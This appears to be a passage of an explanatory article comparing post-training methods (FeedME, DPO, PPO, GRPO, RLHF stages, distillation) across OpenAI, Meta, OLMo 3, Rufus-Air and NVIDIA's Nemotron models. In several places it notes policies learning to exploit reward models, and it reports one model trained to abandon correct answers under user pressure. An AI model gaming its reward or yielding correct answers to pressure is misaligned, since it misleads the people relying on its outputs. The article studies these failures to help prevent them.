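OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, which it sold to developers, with a method it called FeedME. This is SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model responses that annotators had rated 7 out of 7, so it amounts to fine-tuning on the best samples, with people instead of a reward model selecting them. Many outsiders assumed in 2022 that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. OpenAI then published an index of its models that gave the actual method, and a comment on *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* summarises it. OpenAI trained the successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO, and Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* calls it "a true reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF) model".

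The mistake mattered because it led people to blame reinforcement learning for a fault in a model trained without it. The model, text-davinci-002, often gave nearly the same answer each time it was given the same prompt, a problem known as mode collapse, and one post speculated that RLHF was responsible. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more mode collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models.

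Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of PPO either. OpenAI warned that even models trained with the same method might have used different data.

### Llama 3's rounds of DPO

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for models of up to 405 billion parameters. In each round, annotators compared responses from recent models and could edit the preferred response to improve it. Meta fitted a reward model to the comparisons, typically sampled 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and kept the highest-scoring one for SFT. It then ran DPO, mainly on the latest batches of comparisons, so that the pairs stayed close to the current policy's outputs.

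Llama 3's training therefore used a separate reward model and fresh samples in every round, but no reinforcement learning algorithm. Meta's developers also tried PPO, but reported that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. They didn't publish the scores for this comparison, so readers can't tell how well they had tuned PPO.

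They also excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the DPO loss, because training on them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. They added a small SFT term on the chosen responses, partly to stop the probability of those responses from falling, so preference displacement was evidently a concern at this scale.

### OLMo 3's model-made pairs

The Allen Institute for AI published its data and checkpoints for every stage of OLMo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Think version, which reasons at length before it answers, and an Instruct version for everyday chat. The Instruct version went through SFT, DPO on 259,922 model-made pairs, and reinforcement learning on about 172,000 prompts.

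The team used DPO because more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made the Think model worse. The same responses helped when the team paired them with much weaker ones from Qwen3-0.6B.

Contrast mattered for the Instruct model as well. The team first tried to modernise an older dataset by using a better judge and better models to write the responses. The average score on nine tests didn't improve, perhaps because both responses in a pair were now good:

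| Preference data used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| Older OLMo 2 pairs | 55.5 |
| New judge and new response models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Pairs from a large and a small model only | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair combined | 60.4 |

Better pairs added five points over the first modernised dataset, with the same training method. Most of the nine tests measure knowledge, reasoning or coding, so the scores are weak evidence about tone. As a side effect, the large-and-small pairs made the model more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure.

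Ettinger and colleagues also found a bias towards length. In a fifth of the large-and-small pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat and multi-turn conversations, the team kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores, but the developers almost always preferred using the model that gave shorter answers, and it was also stronger after reinforcement learning. They suggest that concise answers made better use of the limited space for each response during that stage.

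On AlpacaEval, performance stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, so the team tuned the size of the dataset as it would a learning rate.

### Rufus-Air and the most gameable reward

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Amazon trained from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of which are active for each token. The team commissioned no new human labels. After SFT on nine million public examples, they used reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, software tasks and web search, in that order, and then finished with RLHF.

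They ordered the stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward. A test suite is hard to fool, but a reward model can overrate an answer that merely looks good. If RLHF came first, the policy could learn to exploit the reward model early and carry that behaviour into later stages. Putting it last shortens the time the policy spends optimising the most exploitable reward. The team ran the instruction-following stage early, even though it used a language model as judge, because the model already followed instructions fairly well and had little to gain by fooling the judge.

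RLHF can still erode the earlier gains when it runs last, because it updates the same parameters. The team therefore monitored other abilities, and in the final run none of the reported scores moved by more than 1.3 points. In earlier trials, training on unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data damaged coding and instruction following. Prompts from HelpSteer3 were more varied, but the responses were hard for the reward model to score, and scientific reasoning got worse.

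Rufus-Air's final run used 75,815 filtered prompts from Anthropic's data, without the human choices that came with them. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model, scored the model's new responses, and GRPO updated the policy. Chang and colleagues chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own responses instead of a fixed dataset.

They added a length penalty because answers had grown longer during SFT and the earlier reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful. The penalty lowers the score of an overlong response only if that score is positive. One likely reason is that shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it. Halving a score of −4, for example, would raise it to −2. But the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary, so whether a long answer is penalized can depend on the prompt as well as on the quality of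 the answer.

| Arena-Hard v2 win rate | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Official GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% | 55.0% |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% | 60.3% |

On this test, Claude Sonnet 4 compares each response with one from an early version of GPT-4. RLHF helped most with creative writing, but Rufus-Air still trailed the official model that GLM's developers built from the same base. Chang and colleagues say they haven't tried a reward model tuned for style. They also don't report training the same checkpoint with DPO, so the gains show that this RLHF stage worked but leave open whether DPO would have done as well.

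### NVIDIA's Nemotron models

NVIDIA reached a different conclusion about the order of stages. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable than NVIDIA's earlier staged approach and less prone to reward hacking. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA combined the two approaches, using a reward model for human preferences throughout the main stage, which covered 21 kinds of task, and adding a separate RLHF stage at the end. Amazon and NVIDIA used different models, data and rewards, so comparing their reports can't show which order is better.

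NVIDIA still collects new human preferences, which it combined with HelpSteer3 and part of a public dataset from the Arena leaderboard to train Nemotron 3 Super's reward model. The reward model is generative, meaning it writes out its reasoning before scoring a pair of responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites research suggesting that such models handle unfamiliar responses better than ordinary Bradley-Terry models and are harder to exploit. They can also follow written principles, so a developer can change what counts as a good answer without retraining the reward model.

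*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it was smaller or less capable than the policy. NVIDIA responded by building a new reward model from Ultra. Rufus-Air's developers took that risk by using an 8-billion-parameter reward model to train a 106-billion-parameter policy, although a short final stage limited the time available for exploitation.

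For the latest version, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA copied the model partway through training and trained the copy to specialize in preferences, mainly with RLHF. A reward model compared each of the copy's responses with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B and scored it on several criteria. NVIDIA then transferred what this "alignment teacher" had learned to the main model, along with the skills of specialists in reasoning, software and vision.

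The transfer is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's probabilities. The main model, the student, writes a response, and for each token the update uses the advantage

A = log π_teacher(token | context) − log π_student(token | context)

If the teacher gives a comforting word a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.1, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1, and the update makes the student more likely to produce that word. The update has the same form as REINFORCE, but the score for every token comes from the teacher instead of a reward model. In the second round, NVIDIA replaced the teacher's probability with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student. The advantage then can't fall below log 0.8, or about −0.22, however low a probability the teacher gives a token.

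Chat quality improved more slowly than reasoning during the first round, so NVIDIA raised the alignment teacher's share of the prompts from 20% to 30% in the second. It used an internal chat benchmark to measure the effect of RLHF, so outsiders can't check the result. Lightning, the smaller model in the same release, went through only SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning and for style

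Nearly all recent recipes include reinforcement learning, but much of it does not involve human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes preference tuning as good at shaping taste but poor at shaping correctness. It adds that developers of reasoning models and agents often skip it. Such a developer's use of GRPO on mathematics problems is weak evidence of how best to teach a warm tone.

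OLMo 3's published checkpoints separate the two uses better than most. AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFEval checks precise instructions such as word limits:

| Test and Instruct model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, 7 billion parameters | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2, 32 billion | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| AIME 2025, 7 billion | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
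| AIME 2025, 32 billion | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval, 7 billion | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| IFEval, 32 billion | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

DPO produced the whole gain on AlpacaEval, the test closest to general preferences about answers, and reinforcement learning then reduced the score somewhat. Mathematics scores improved at both stages. The ability to follow precise instructions improved mainly with reinforcement learning, which fits the controlled result that GRPO beats DPO when a program can check the answer.

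About 29% of the prompts in the last stage were general chat without checkable answers, and a language model scored the responses from 0 to 1. The AlpacaEval score fell even though the reward included this judgement of chat quality. The decline may reflect the mixture of tasks, a mismatch between the language model's scoring and AlpacaEval's, or the choice of checkpoint. The table can't show how RLHF with a strong reward model would have performed in place of DPO.

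Length penalties also differ between the two uses. When an automatic check identifies the right answers, a developer can shorten responses without risking much accuracy. For Nemotron 3.5's video specialist, NVIDIA reduced the reward for long, correct reasoning by at most 5%, so a long correct answer still earned far more than a wrong one. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a run that initially penalised length only in responses scoring no better than their group's average. RLHF has no automatic check for right answers, so a length penalty may remove useful detail along with the padding.

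### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their methods in much less detail. In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI outlines a process of SFT on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. It says the choice and weighting of those rewards shape the model's behaviour, but doesn't give the weights.

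Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and training for selected character traits as training techniques. Constitutional AI replaces some human labels with a language model's judgements, guided by written principles. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, and says that the model helps with these processes.

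These documents are evidence that all three companies still trained with reinforcement learning in 2025. They don't state how many human comparisons the companies used, which algorithm they used to train on them, or what happened when a team left out a stage. Outsiders therefore can't use the quality of a commercial chatbot as evidence for PPO, GRPO or any other method of learning from preferences.

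### What adoption can show

Llama 3 showed that a developer could build a competitive general assistant with 405 billion parameters without a reinforcement learning algorithm. The later move towards GRPO doesn't show that DPO would have failed on the newer models.

The method that takes fewer resources can differ from one training project to another. PPO would have required Meta to run several very large models at once, and DPO avoided much of that computation. Amazon's team had already run six stages of reinforcement learning on the same software by the time it reached RLHF. The team needed to add only a reward model and a set of prompts, whereas DPO on the model's own responses would have required building a new set of pairs.

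Training recipes also depend partly on habit. Chang and colleagues kept an order from earlier experiments, training reasoning before instruction following. They say their overall order worked, but they don't claim to have shown that it was best. OLMo 3's DPO stage likewise continued a recipe that the Allen Institute for AI had used for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

The recipes also aren't independent evidence for a method. OLMo 3 and Rufus-Air both use DeepSeek's GRPO, and both use models from Alibaba's Qwen family to judge responses. NVIDIA started from a Qwen model when training one of Nemotron's reward models. Preferences can also enter a recipe before any stage labeled preference training. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's SFT data, NVIDIA sampled several chat responses from another company's model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so even SFT passed on learned preferences.

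When developers do run a controlled test, they usually vary the data or one setting within a method. Chang and colleagues tested GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can turn a tiny difference in reward into a full-sized update. They trained versions with and without the division in the web-search stage, where a language model scored the answers. The version without it scored higher at every matched evaluation, rising from 55.8 to 64.8 while the other rose from 49.7 to 58.7. OLMo 3's developers also dropped the division. The result is useful to anyone training on noisy scores, but both versions used reinforcement learning and fresh samples, so the test doesn't show whether GRPO is better than DPO.
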